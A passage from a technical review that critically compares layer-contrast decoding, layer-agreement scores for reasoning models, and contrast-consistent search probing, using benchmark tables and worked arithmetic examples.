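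To decide what to skip, Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured the drop in MC1 on TruthfulQA validation questions. They then skipped the layers that mattered most, up to eight in the 8B model. The score for each token is

$$\log p_{\mathrm{full}}(x) - \lambda \log p_{\mathrm{pruned}}(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast. It was between 1.0 and 1.5 for TruthfulQA and between 0.1 and 0.3 for the other question-answering tasks. The TruthfulQA column below multiplies the share of written answers judged truthful by the share judged informative, and the others give accuracy. All figures are percentages.

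| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Greedy | 37.3 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DoLa | 52.6 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PruneCD | 79.0 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Greedy | 37.9 | 52.3 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DoLa | 53.4 | 52.3 | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PruneCD | 60.0 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
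| Llama-3.2-1B | Greedy | 37.6 | 33.4 | 59.2 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DoLa | 51.2 | 33.4 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PruneCD | 58.1 | 34.2 | 61.7 | 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | Greedy | 59.8 | 65.6 | 73.7 | 51.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | DoLa | 71.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | PruneCD | 77.3 | 66.6 | 74.3 | 54.1 |

DoLa's TruthfulQA gains could come from its repetition penalty, even if the layer contrast does almost nothing. On Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa lowered the share of truthful answers from 88.9% to 79.1% and raised the share of informative ones from 42.0% to 66.5%, as would happen if the model refused less often. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, so a penalty that counts the prompt's tokens makes that reply less likely. Yu and colleagues don't say whether greedy decoding had the same penalty.

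PruneCD's 79.0% is also hard to interpret because the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then explained why, and the automated judges counted such answers as both truthful and informative. On GSM8K, which is better evidence, PruneCD's accuracy was 2.6 to 4.6 points higher than greedy decoding's. For Llama-3.1-8B, that was 56 more problems solved out of 1,319. On TriviaQA, PruneCD gained at most 1.1 points.

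Yu and colleagues come closest to comparing several variants under equal tuning. They tuned every method separately for each benchmark, including Activation Decoding and END, which adjust token probabilities using entropy measured across the model's activations or layers. Across the three Llama models, Activation Decoding gained 1.3 to 2.8 points on GSM8K, while END's results ranged from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 0.5. The tuning was still unequal, because DoLa chose between only two layer ranges while PruneCD could vary both the number of skipped layers and $\lambda$. In a second test, PruneCD used the layers chosen on TruthfulQA and a $\lambda$ of 0.2 for every task. It still gained 2.1 to 4.3 points on GSM8K, while DoLa, with its layer range also fixed, scored between 1.4 points below greedy decoding and 1.0 above.

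### Outside English

*Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already used layer skipping to fix a different problem. When Mistral-7B solved mathematics problems in Chinese, its readouts favoured English and contained hardly any Chinese tokens until the last few layers.

DoLa then subtracts the wrong distribution, because the early layer gives high probabilities to English words that the last layer gives almost no probability, and tiny probabilities to the Chinese words that are still plausible. The contrast changes little if those tiny probabilities are similar, but it can do harm if they differ by chance. A token with an early probability of $10^{-8}$ gets a hundred times the boost of one with $10^{-6}$, even though the difference may not be meaningful.

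Zhu and colleagues skip a block of layers, an eighth of the total (four in a 32-layer model), and run the rest, so that the weaker prediction is still in the target language. In one version, they choose the block at random from the lower half of the model, excluding the first few layers. In the other, they place it just before a sharp change in the entropy of the readouts. They tested both versions on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and on three English benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

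| Model | Test | Normal | DoLa | Random block | Entropy-based block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11 languages | 24.5 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 11 languages | 10.3 | 5.8 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 11 languages | 14.6 | 14.8 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11 languages | 38.5 | 37.9 | 42.7 | 40.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11 languages | 15.5 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| Mistral-7B | English only | 36.9 | 36.9 | 40.6 | 41.6 |
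| DeepSeek-7B | English only | 17.1 | 10.6 | 19.6 | 20.8 |
| Baichuan2-7B | English only | 20.5 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | English only | 44.6 | 41.3 | 45.9 | 44.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | English only | 24.1 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 28.0 |

Layer skipping improves every average, but a language mismatch between early and late readouts can't fully explain why DoLa hurts performance. DoLa also hurts DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B in English, where both readouts use the same language.

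Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the upper layers matter in Mistral-7B. They skipped the same block but also stopped the computation there, as DoLa does. With the entropy-based block, MGSM accuracy fell from 28.7% to 22.9%. With the random block, they report a fall from 29.2% to 26.7%, but the 11 scores in their table average 24.3%, slightly below normal decoding. The correct average strengthens their case that the upper layers matter, because it means stopping early removes the whole gain over normal decoding.

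Yu and colleagues compared this method with PruneCD on the three Llama models, using the same number of skipped layers and a fixed $\lambda$. PruneCD scored 0.1 to 1.1 points higher on TriviaQA and 0.6 to 1.7 points higher on StrategyQA, so choosing layers by their effect on TruthfulQA seems to help only a little on these tasks. With the 8B model, both methods scored below greedy decoding on StrategyQA.

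### Choosing the layer by attention

Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's division but replace its rule for selecting the layer. At each layer, they average the attention weights over all heads, which gives a distribution over the earlier tokens. The first of their three rules picks the layer whose distribution has the largest JSD from the last layer's. The second picks the layer with the most spread-out attention, and the third picks the layer with the most concentrated attention.

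On LLaMA-7B, the concentrated-attention rule raised MC2 to 62.8%, compared with 40.4% for normal decoding and 56.5% for DoLa. But Chuang and colleagues had reported 63.8% for DoLa on the same model. The best attention rule scored below DoLa's originally published MC2 at all four LLaMA sizes, so its advantage over DoLa on MC2 depends on a reproduction of DoLa that scored lower than the original. At the two largest sizes, the reproduction also used weights rounded to 8 bits. On FACTOR, the best attention rule beat DoLa by at most 2 points on any LLaMA model.

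On Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa scored 57.4% on MC2 when choosing from layers 0 to 15, and the attention-JSD rule scored 57.5% when choosing from layers 16 to 31. Flat readouts would explain why the scores are so close, since dividing by any flat readout has the same effect. But they would not explain why both scores are 8 points above normal decoding, when Da Silva and colleagues found no gain on the closely related Llama-3-8B.

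The scoring might explain this. Sakai and colleagues say they follow DoLa's evaluation protocol. If they also left out the final softmax, longer answers had an advantage, because a uniform readout would add 11.76 to an answer's score for each token. This model's results on FACTOR were mixed. All four rules gained 3.2 to 3.5 points on Wikipedia passages, but on news DoLa gained only 0.3 and the attention rules lost 0.8 to 1.0.

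The failure is much more severe on Gemma-2-2B, where DoLa cut accuracy on FACTOR News from 67.7% to 46.5% and the best attention rule reached only 52.7%. This model's early readouts may be too confident rather than too flat. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, Da Silva and colleagues saw early layers give their top token a probability of nearly 1. The probability of such a token can barely rise in later layers, so DoLa favours any plausible alternative even when the token is right, as in the example of Washington's largest city.

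### Adjusting the final logits

SLED (self logits evolution decoding) drops the division. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes the method as comparing the final logits with those of earlier layers to estimate which tokens the model's internal knowledge supports, then moving the final logits towards that estimate by an approximate gradient step. One setting limits the change to the most probable tokens, and another, the evolution rate, controls its size. Google Research's *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* presents the use of every layer as SLED's main difference from ordinary decoding. Using every layer avoids relying on one badly chosen layer, but an average over many uninformative readouts could still be uninformative.

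Zhang et al. (2024) tested SLED on multiple-choice questions, open-ended answers and chain-of-thought reasoning, and reported improvements of up to 20% over existing decoding methods. This maximum is a poor guide to the typical gain, and Yu and colleagues did not include SLED in their comparison.

SLED also needs tuning for each model. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) had to update SLED's code for newer models, with help from its developers, and searched for new settings on GSM8K. In one of the paper's examples, a StrategyQA question asks whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. Greedy decoding and SLED both stated that the event is for athletes with disabilities but wrongly concluded that he could not, and DoLa also answered incorrectly.

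The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists further designs but does not test them against each other. One extrapolates token probabilities beyond the last layer, and another contrasts strong and weak combinations of the specialised subnetworks in a mixture-of-experts model.

### Encoder-decoder models

All the models so far use a single stack of layers to process the prompt and generate the answer. T5 has two stacks. An encoder processes the prompt, and a decoder generates the answer, using the encoder's output at every layer through cross-attention. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (Sun, Yong and colleagues, 2025) applied DoLa to the decoder of FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as including a given word.

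DoLa raised accuracy from 20.4% to 22.9% on the smallest model but lowered it from 26.4% to 23.0% on Base, from 26.9% to 26.7% on Large and from 28.8% to 25.3% on XL. Sun and colleagues attribute the drops to cross-attention, which keeps changing the decoder's hidden states and makes its readouts unstable. These changes helped in one case, where the required word "lacking" rose from 3,992nd at layer 12 of the 24-layer decoder to 180th at layer 22 and fifth at the end, and DoLa moved it to first place.

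Some of the losses reflect how the benchmark scores responses. When asked for a blog post ending in "Naomi thanks you for reading", the XL model without DoLa wrote only that sentence, which passed the check. With DoLa, it wrote an actual post but failed because it left out the ending.

Sun and colleagues then steered the hidden states directly. For each of 100 proverbs with an instruction asking for an unusual ending, they computed how the hidden state at one decoder layer would have to change to favour the requested word over the familiar one. Adding the average of these changes during generation raised FLAN-T5-Large's score from 52.0% to 99.7% on 300 other proverbs. Unlike DoLa, this method requires examples with known right and wrong words, and Sun and colleagues report no DoLa result on the proverbs.

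## When layer agreement and correctness diverge

On average, a model's layers agree more when its answer is right. But on a single question, the answer can be right or wrong whether the layers agree early or the prediction changes in late layers.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers agree early | An easy question, or an answer the model only has to copy from its own reasoning | A common misconception that the model learned as fact |
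| Layers revise late | GPT-2 finding "plasma" in its last layers | GPT-J copying false labels in its late layers |

A score that rewards agreement between layers works for the easy question and the copied labels, but it gives a high rating to the misconception and a low one to the correct answer, "plasma". Its usefulness therefore depends on how often a model's layers agree on a wrong answer and how often later layers correct an earlier mistake.

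### Late revision and right answers

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, treat revision in late layers as a good sign. They studied reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, and measured how deep in the network the prediction for each token settled.

For every token, they apply the logit lens at each layer and compute the JSD between that layer's distribution and the last layer's. The settling depth of token $t$ is the first layer at which the JSD is 0.5 or less:

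$$c_t = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{JSD}(p_{t,\ell},\,p_{t,L}) \le 0.5\}.$$

A deep-thinking token settles only in roughly the last 15% of the layers, from layer $\lceil 0.85L\rceil$ on. In a model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens among all $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$\mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{c_t \ge \lceil 0.85L\rceil\}.$$

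Chen and colleagues want a strict definition of settling, so at each layer they take the lowest JSD reached so far. This gives exactly the same $c_t$ as using each layer's own JSD. If the predicted distribution for a token comes close to the final one at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 35, the settling depth is still 10. Prediction depth, the measure used by Kim and colleagues, would be 35 if the top token changed in between.

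In one answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, predictions of words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while predictions of whatever followed "+" or "=" settled in late layers. LLaMA-7B showed a similar pattern, with function words settling early and dates settling late.

The main experiment covered eight model variants: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, each at three reasoning levels, plus Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from three competition mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 answers per question, sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups.

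The correlation was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark and averaged 0.687. The best confidence score, which measures how far the final distribution is from uniform, averaged 0.605, and preferring shorter answers averaged 0.594.

These correlations look stronger than they are because averaging within groups removes the variation between individual answers. If accuracy in the five groups were 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, the correlation could be 1, even though the ratio would hardly help identify wrong answers. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 do.

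Answer length also complicates the use of the deep-thinking ratio as a signal of correctness. Only GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning level did better with longer answers on most benchmarks. For the other seven variants, accuracy has an average correlation of 0.75 with shortness and 0.68 with the deep-thinking ratio, and shortness and the ratio are probably related. In one pair of answers to the same geometry problem, the wrong answer had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and the right one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong answer therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the right one about 710, so if these tokens measure effort, the model put far more effort into the wrong answer.

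The ratio may partly reflect writing style, since a compact derivation has more symbols and fewer filler words than a rambling one. Comparing tokens of the same kind, such as the numbers after an equals sign, would test this.

Question difficulty could also produce the correlation. Suppose all answers to an easy question have a ratio of 20% and nine in ten are right, while all answers to a hard question have a ratio of 12% and three in ten are right. The ratio would then predict which question the model answers more accurately, but it couldn't help choose between two answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they formed the groups separately for each question.

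### Choosing between answers to one question

Their second experiment avoids the difficulty problem because it compares answers to the same question. The method, Think@n, begins generating 48 answers and computes the deep-thinking ratio of each from its first 50 tokens. It finishes only the 24 answers with the highest ratios and takes a majority vote among them. Think@n uses 48% to 50% fewer tokens than self-consistency with all 48 answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten trials.

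| Model | Answers that vote | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | All 48 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 24 most confident | 87.3 | 91.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 24 with highest ratio | 94.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | All 48 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24 most confident | 86.7 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
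| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24 with highest ratio | 90.0 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 69.7 |

Think@n matches or beats the full vote in all eight comparisons, by up to 3.4 points, and beats selection by confidence in seven. The gains are small. Each mathematics benchmark has 30 problems, so Qwen's gains on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 amount to one problem each. The baseline is also uncertain, because a second table lists the full vote of GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 as 90.0% instead of 92.7%.

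A vote among 24 randomly chosen answers would save just as many tokens without using the deep-thinking ratio, and it might be nearly as accurate as a vote among 48. The main comparison doesn't include this control, so it's hard to tell how much the ratio contributes.

It is also unclear how the first 50 tokens could measure effort. They make up less than 1% of the average GPT-OSS answer on AIME 2025, which has about 6,400 tokens, and both sample answers to the geometry problem use them to restate the question. Yet 50 tokens gave 94.7% on that benchmark, compared with 92.0% to 92.7% for prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens and 94.0% for whole answers. If the effect is real, the ratio may reflect how the model starts an answer rather than how much effort it puts into the solution.

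### Disagreement as a sign of hallucination

In *Listen to the Layers*, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite hypothesis, that an unstable representation in the middle layers suggests a hallucination. They argue that models recall facts mainly in those layers, so a successfully recalled fact should have a stable representation there. Their decoding method, CoCoA (confusion and consistency aware), penalizes text whose middle-layer representations are unstable.

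CoCoA steps in only where at least two next tokens are plausible, meaning that each has at least 0.3 of the top token's probability. It continues the text from each of these tokens to produce several candidate spans. For each span $S$, it averages the hidden states of the span's tokens at every layer in the middle third of the network, such as layers 10 to 21 of 32. One version then measures how much the direction of this average, $H_j$, changes from one layer to the next:

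$$D(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\big(1-\cos(H_j,H_{j+1})\big),$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the first and last middle layers and $N$ is their number. Another version compares each middle layer with the final layer. The main decoder picks the span with the highest value of

$$\log p(S)\,\big(1+\alpha D(S)\big).$$

Because $\log p(S)$ is negative, a larger disagreement lowers the score, and it does so more for less probable spans. In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, one span has a log-probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.10, and another has −2.1 and 0.02. Their scores are −2.20 and about −2.14, so CoCoA picks the second span even though the first is more probable.

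The table gives truthfulness multiplied by informativeness for written TruthfulQA answers, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The CoCoA column shows results for a method that uses disagreement between consecutive layers.

| Model | Greedy | DoLa | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 44.1 | 50.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.9 | 48.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 32.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.7 | 27.5 | 40.2 |
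| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.2 | 34.3 | 51.9 |

CoCoA improves Llama and Mistral but not the three Qwen models. The version that compares with the final layer raises Qwen2.5-7B to 44.8 but leaves the two larger Qwen models below greedy decoding. Results were mixed on other tasks, each tested with one or two models. Llama-3.1-8B solved 71.8% of the 1,319 GSM8K problems instead of 70.6%, a gain of 16 problems. The share of XSum news summaries judged truthful rose from 73.1% to 76.9%. But on NQ-Swap, where a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, Qwen2.5-14B's exact matches fell from 44.9% to 41.1%.

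Part of CoCoA's gain comes from comparing whole spans, which requires no information about layers. With $\alpha = 0$, the layer term disappears and the decoder chooses the most probable span. This raised Llama's score from 37.8 to 42.2, about a third of the full gain. When refusals are excluded, span comparison accounts for more than half of the gain. At $\alpha = 100$, the score fell back to 43.8, little better than at $\alpha = 0$.

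Even this split is rough, because the runs probably used different sets of questions. Subbalakshmi and colleagues say they used all 817 questions. But the truthfulness figures for greedy decoding on every model, and for CoCoA at $\alpha = 1$, are multiples of 0.25%, as they would be with a sample of 400. The refusal rate at $\alpha = 0$, 23.26%, matches 190 out of 817 questions but no whole number out of 400.

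The paper also reports that CoCoA's score separates correct from hallucinated answers, with $p$-values below $10^{-13}$. That score combines layer disagreement with the span's probability, so the test doesn't show that disagreement alone separates them. The paper gives no AUROC for disagreement.

### Do these findings conflict?

The scores used by Think@n, CoCoA, and Xie and colleagues measure different things. Think@n keeps answers with more late revision, while CoCoA takes the opposite approach and rejects text with more disagreement. Xie and colleagues' internal consistency score seems closer to CoCoA's approach.

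| | Internal consistency | Deep-thinking ratio | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The answer token | Every token of the answer | The tokens of a candidate span |
| What it compares | The more likely of two answer words | Distributions over the whole vocabulary | Directions of averaged hidden states |
| Layers | Every layer with the last | Every layer with the last, to find where tokens settle | The middle third, with each other or with the last |
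| Models | Llama-2, Mistral and Mixtral | Reasoning models | Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 |
| What it ranks | Reasoning paths for one question | Pooled answers, and answers to one question | Continuations at one point in the text |
| What it favors | More agreement | More late settling | Less disagreement |

A single answer could score well on all three measures. In the correct response to the geometry problem, 19.0% of the tokens settled late. The answer token is only one of 3,725, so the layer where it settles has almost no effect on that figure. A token can also be stable through the middle third of the network and change in the last few layers, and CoCoA's consecutive-layer version would miss that change.

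Comparing layers' top choices can give a different result from comparing their distributions. Suppose an intermediate layer gives "Yes" and "No" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the last layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The top choices differ, so the layers disagree under internal consistency. But the JSD is only 0.40 bits, so the token counts as settled under the deep-thinking threshold. The top choices can also match before the token has settled. Suppose an intermediate layer gives the final token a probability of 0.2 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of others, and the last layer gives it 0.99. Both layers rank the same token first, but the JSD is about 0.57 bits, so the token does not yet count as settled.

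The choice of distance alone can reverse a result. Chen and colleagues computed the deep-thinking ratio for GPT-OSS-120B at its medium level using different distances. The ratio's correlations with accuracy on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 were 0.869 and 0.895 with JSD, −0.698 and 0.409 with KL divergence, and 0.633 and 0.172 with cosine distance between hidden states, the type of distance CoCoA uses. Even with cosine distance, more late change went with higher accuracy, so the choice of distance doesn't fully explain why the two papers' results differ.

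Layer agreement also depends on where a token appears in the response. In the GPT-OSS answer, the number "13" settled in late layers when it first appeared and in earlier layers when the model repeated it. Internal consistency is measured at the answer token, after the written reasoning, which may already state the conclusion. Early agreement may then only mean that the model is copying that conclusion, which it can do as easily when the conclusion is wrong. A reasoning model could therefore revise its predictions for many tokens in late layers while it works out the answer, then show almost perfect agreement between layers when it states that answer.

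Scores from different reasoning modes aren't comparable. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose but the deep-thinking ratio fell. They suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens, so each token needs less revision in the later layers. Internal consistency scores also aren't comparable when some answers use written reasoning and others don't.

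The findings are therefore compatible, but the interpretations still conflict. If change in the late layers reflects useful work, penalizing disagreement between layers could remove good answers, but if it reflects confusion, Think@n should not help. A direct test, which neither paper includes, would compute both scores on the same sampled answers, separately for each question and with answer length held constant.

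### A measure of depth that hardly varies

In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between Qwen2.5-Math-7B's "reasoning depth" and the correctness of its answers across 500 GSM8K problems ($r = 0.03$, $p = 0.48$). Their depth score is a weighted sum of three quantities based on the size of the hidden states at each layer. It doesn't use layer predictions, so the result doesn't directly test whether agreement between layers is related to correctness.

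Two of these three quantities are fixed by definition. The share of layers whose hidden states are larger than the median is always about half, and the share of layers with unusually large changes in size is always about a quarter, because "unusually large" means the top quarter. Only the third, which measures how unevenly size varies between layers, can differ from problem to problem. More than 90% of the depth scores fell within 0.01 of one another.

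There was so little variation that the lack of a correlation is weak evidence about how depth relates to accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues also found seven "reasoning hops" both with and without written reasoning, and took this as a sign that the internal computation was similar. But the quarter rule selects seven of the model's 28 layers whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

### Errors made with confidence

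Among wrong answers, confident errors seem the most likely to show early agreement between layers. *The Alignment Paradox* defines confident errors as wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. For example, a wrong three-token answer with probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99 meets this threshold because its geometric mean is about 0.956.

The study compared five base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On 22,267 factual questions, the base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061. The size of the increase is uncertain because the counts differ between tables. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise about 35-fold in one table (from 50 to 1,768) and about 10-fold in another (from 92 to 924).

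These errors settled late. In post-trained Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the top token became final at layer 28.4 on average for confident errors and 27.3 for equally confident right answers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the averages were almost identical (35.34 and 35.35). Using the settling layer to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.608 for Mistral and 0.499 for Qwen, the latter no better than guessing.

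Internal consistency would therefore be low for both right and wrong answers. If no earlier layer happened to match, the average score in Mistral would be about 0.12 for errors and 0.15 for right answers. Scores in the Polly puzzle were much higher, partly because that test allows only two answers. Here the readout can rank any of more than 32,000 tokens first, so a layer that doesn't yet encode the answer almost never matches by chance.

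The timing of layer agreement gave little information about which confident answers were wrong, but the hidden states contained more. Probes trained on labelled answers from Mistral reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 at layer 16 and 0.80 to 0.82 at layer 31.

### Layer contrast on confident errors

*The Alignment Paradox* also tests whether contrasting layers can correct these errors. The experiment tried 24 combinations of layer and contrast strength on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers. A setting was acceptable only if it preserved at least 97% of the right answers. The best acceptable settings had a net gain of two to four answers (errors corrected minus right answers lost).

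Stronger corrections did more damage. In Mistral, subtracting a share of layer 20's logits fixed 22 of the 200 errors but lost 16 right answers. In Qwen, a contrast with layer 34 fixed 8 errors and lost 89 right answers. The correct token usually ranked too low to recover easily. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works, its median rank at the final layer was 42nd for Mistral and 16th for Qwen. On TriviaQA, it was sixth for Mistral and fifth for Qwen.

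This contrast differs from standard DoLa, but DoLa couldn't fix most of these errors either. Once the top token has more than 10/11 (about 91%) of the probability, no alternative passes DoLa's plausibility threshold.

A separate test of a DoLa-style contrast appears to show slightly better results, partly because of how the test counts corrections. On Llama-3.1-8B, the contrast eliminated 3.4% of confident errors, while rerunning greedy decoding eliminated 3.2%. On Mistral, the figures were 6.2% and 3.7%. On Qwen3-8B, the contrast eliminated 5.7% of confident errors but lost almost a fifth of the right answers.

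### Layers are not independent witnesses

Layers that agree on an answer do not each provide independent evidence for it, because each layer starts from the sum of everything before it. If layer 12 writes a wrong answer into the residual stream, layers 13 to 31 will show it too unless one of them cancels or outweighs it.

Suppose $n$ layers each cast a vote with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two votes have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average vote is

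$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

The average of $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ independent votes has a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the layers are worth:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With 32 votes and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9 between them, the effective number of independent votes is $32/(1+31\times0.9)$, or about 1.1. This correlation is only illustrative, and real layers would not all have the same one, since neighbouring layers share more than distant ones. But the effective number is only about 1.9 at a correlation of 0.5 and 7.8 at 0.1. Adding layers hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

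The Polly puzzle shows how misleading it can be to assume that readouts are independent. The wrong reasoning path ended in "True", and 21 of 32 readouts matched it. If each readout were independent and had a 60% chance of being right, the 10-readout majority for "True" would multiply the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Someone who started at even odds would be 98% sure of a wrong answer. If the 32 readouts are equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones, the odds rise to roughly 1.15 to 1, a probability of about 54%.

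Repeated sampling has a milder form of the same problem. Runs can take different paths, but they all use the same weights and so share the same learned errors. When *The Alignment Paradox* resampled questions that Mistral had confidently answered wrong, using a temperature of 0.7, the same wrong answer came back 68.4% of the time and the right one 7.1%.

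## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth without labels

In *The Alignment Paradox*, probes on Mistral's hidden states detected confident errors better than the settling layer did, but they required answers already marked right or wrong. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe for cases where nobody can mark the answers. Burns and colleagues set out to answer yes-no questions from a model's hidden states, without using labels or the model's output. They don't expect larger models to remove the need for this, because false outputs can come from the training objective rather than a lack of ability.

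Burns and colleagues assume that few features other than truth take opposite values for a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* disputes this by proving that arbitrary features can do so too.

### Contrast pairs

CCS starts with contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question followed by opposite answers. For example, the question "Is the film review 'I loved this movie' positive or negative?" is followed by "positive" in one copy and "negative" in the other. The researcher only saves the hidden state of each copy's last token, so the model doesn't have to produce an answer.

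One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but the training never uses labels for which is which. Labels can still be used to write the questions, however. AG News sorts articles into four topics, so Burns and colleagues offer the right topic and a randomly chosen wrong one as "choice 1" and "choice 2", in random order. They needed the labels to guarantee that one of the two choices was right.

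### Subtracting the means

The two texts in a pair differ in their last word and in their truth. A probe could easily pick up the first difference, which is useless. To remove it, CCS subtracts from each hidden state the average for its side of the pairs:

$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the mean over all texts that end in "Yes" and $\mu^-$ the mean over all that end in "No". Burns and colleagues do this separately for each wording of the question. They also rescale the vectors, but the method works without that step.

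Suppose that, along one direction in the hidden state, the word "Yes" contributes 6 and the word "No" contributes 2, while a true text adds 1 and a false text subtracts 1. If the right answer to one question is "Yes", its "Yes" version has a value of 7 and its "No" version has a value of 1. If the right answer to a second question is "No", the values are 5 and 3. The "Yes" version is higher both times. The mean is 6 for the "Yes" versions and 2 for the "No" versions. Subtracting each mean from its own versions leaves 1 and −1 for the first question and −1 and 1 for the second, so the true version is now higher both times.

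This works because "Yes" is right for half of the questions. If "Yes" were right for both, the values would be 7 and 1 each time, the means would also be 7 and 1, and subtraction would leave only zeros. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset, which requires labels. The problem is an imbalance in the share of questions whose right answer is "Yes". The share of true texts is always half, because each pair contains one.

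Partial imbalance can also reverse individual pairs. Suppose "Yes" is right for three of four questions, and truth contributes 3, 2, 0.5 and −1.5 to the "Yes" versions and the opposite amounts to the "No" versions. The mean contribution to the "Yes" versions is 1, so subtracting it leaves 2, 1, −0.5 and −2.5. The third question now has the wrong sign, so even a probe that found the truth direction exactly would get it wrong.

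In tests on data from the original study, accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell considerably once the split reached 20 to 80. On RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, the drop came at 10 to 90. CCS therefore tolerates moderate imbalance on these datasets, but a user without labels can't check how severe the imbalance is. The correction that Xie and colleagues apply to internal consistency has the same weakness because it also assumes balanced answers.

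*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that truth may not be the most prominent difference left after the last word's effect is removed, even with balanced questions.

### The two loss terms

A linear probe with weights $\theta$ and bias $b$ turns each centred hidden state into a probability that the text is true, with the sigmoid function $\sigma$ as its last step. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to reduce the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

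$$L_{\mathrm{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

Here $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ the one for the "No" version. The consistency term is zero when the two add up to one. The confidence term is zero when at least one of them is zero. To answer a question after training, CCS averages two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right:

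$$\tilde p = \tfrac12\big(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\big).$$

The table gives the penalties and the resulting "Yes" score for several pairs of probabilities.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss | "Yes" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
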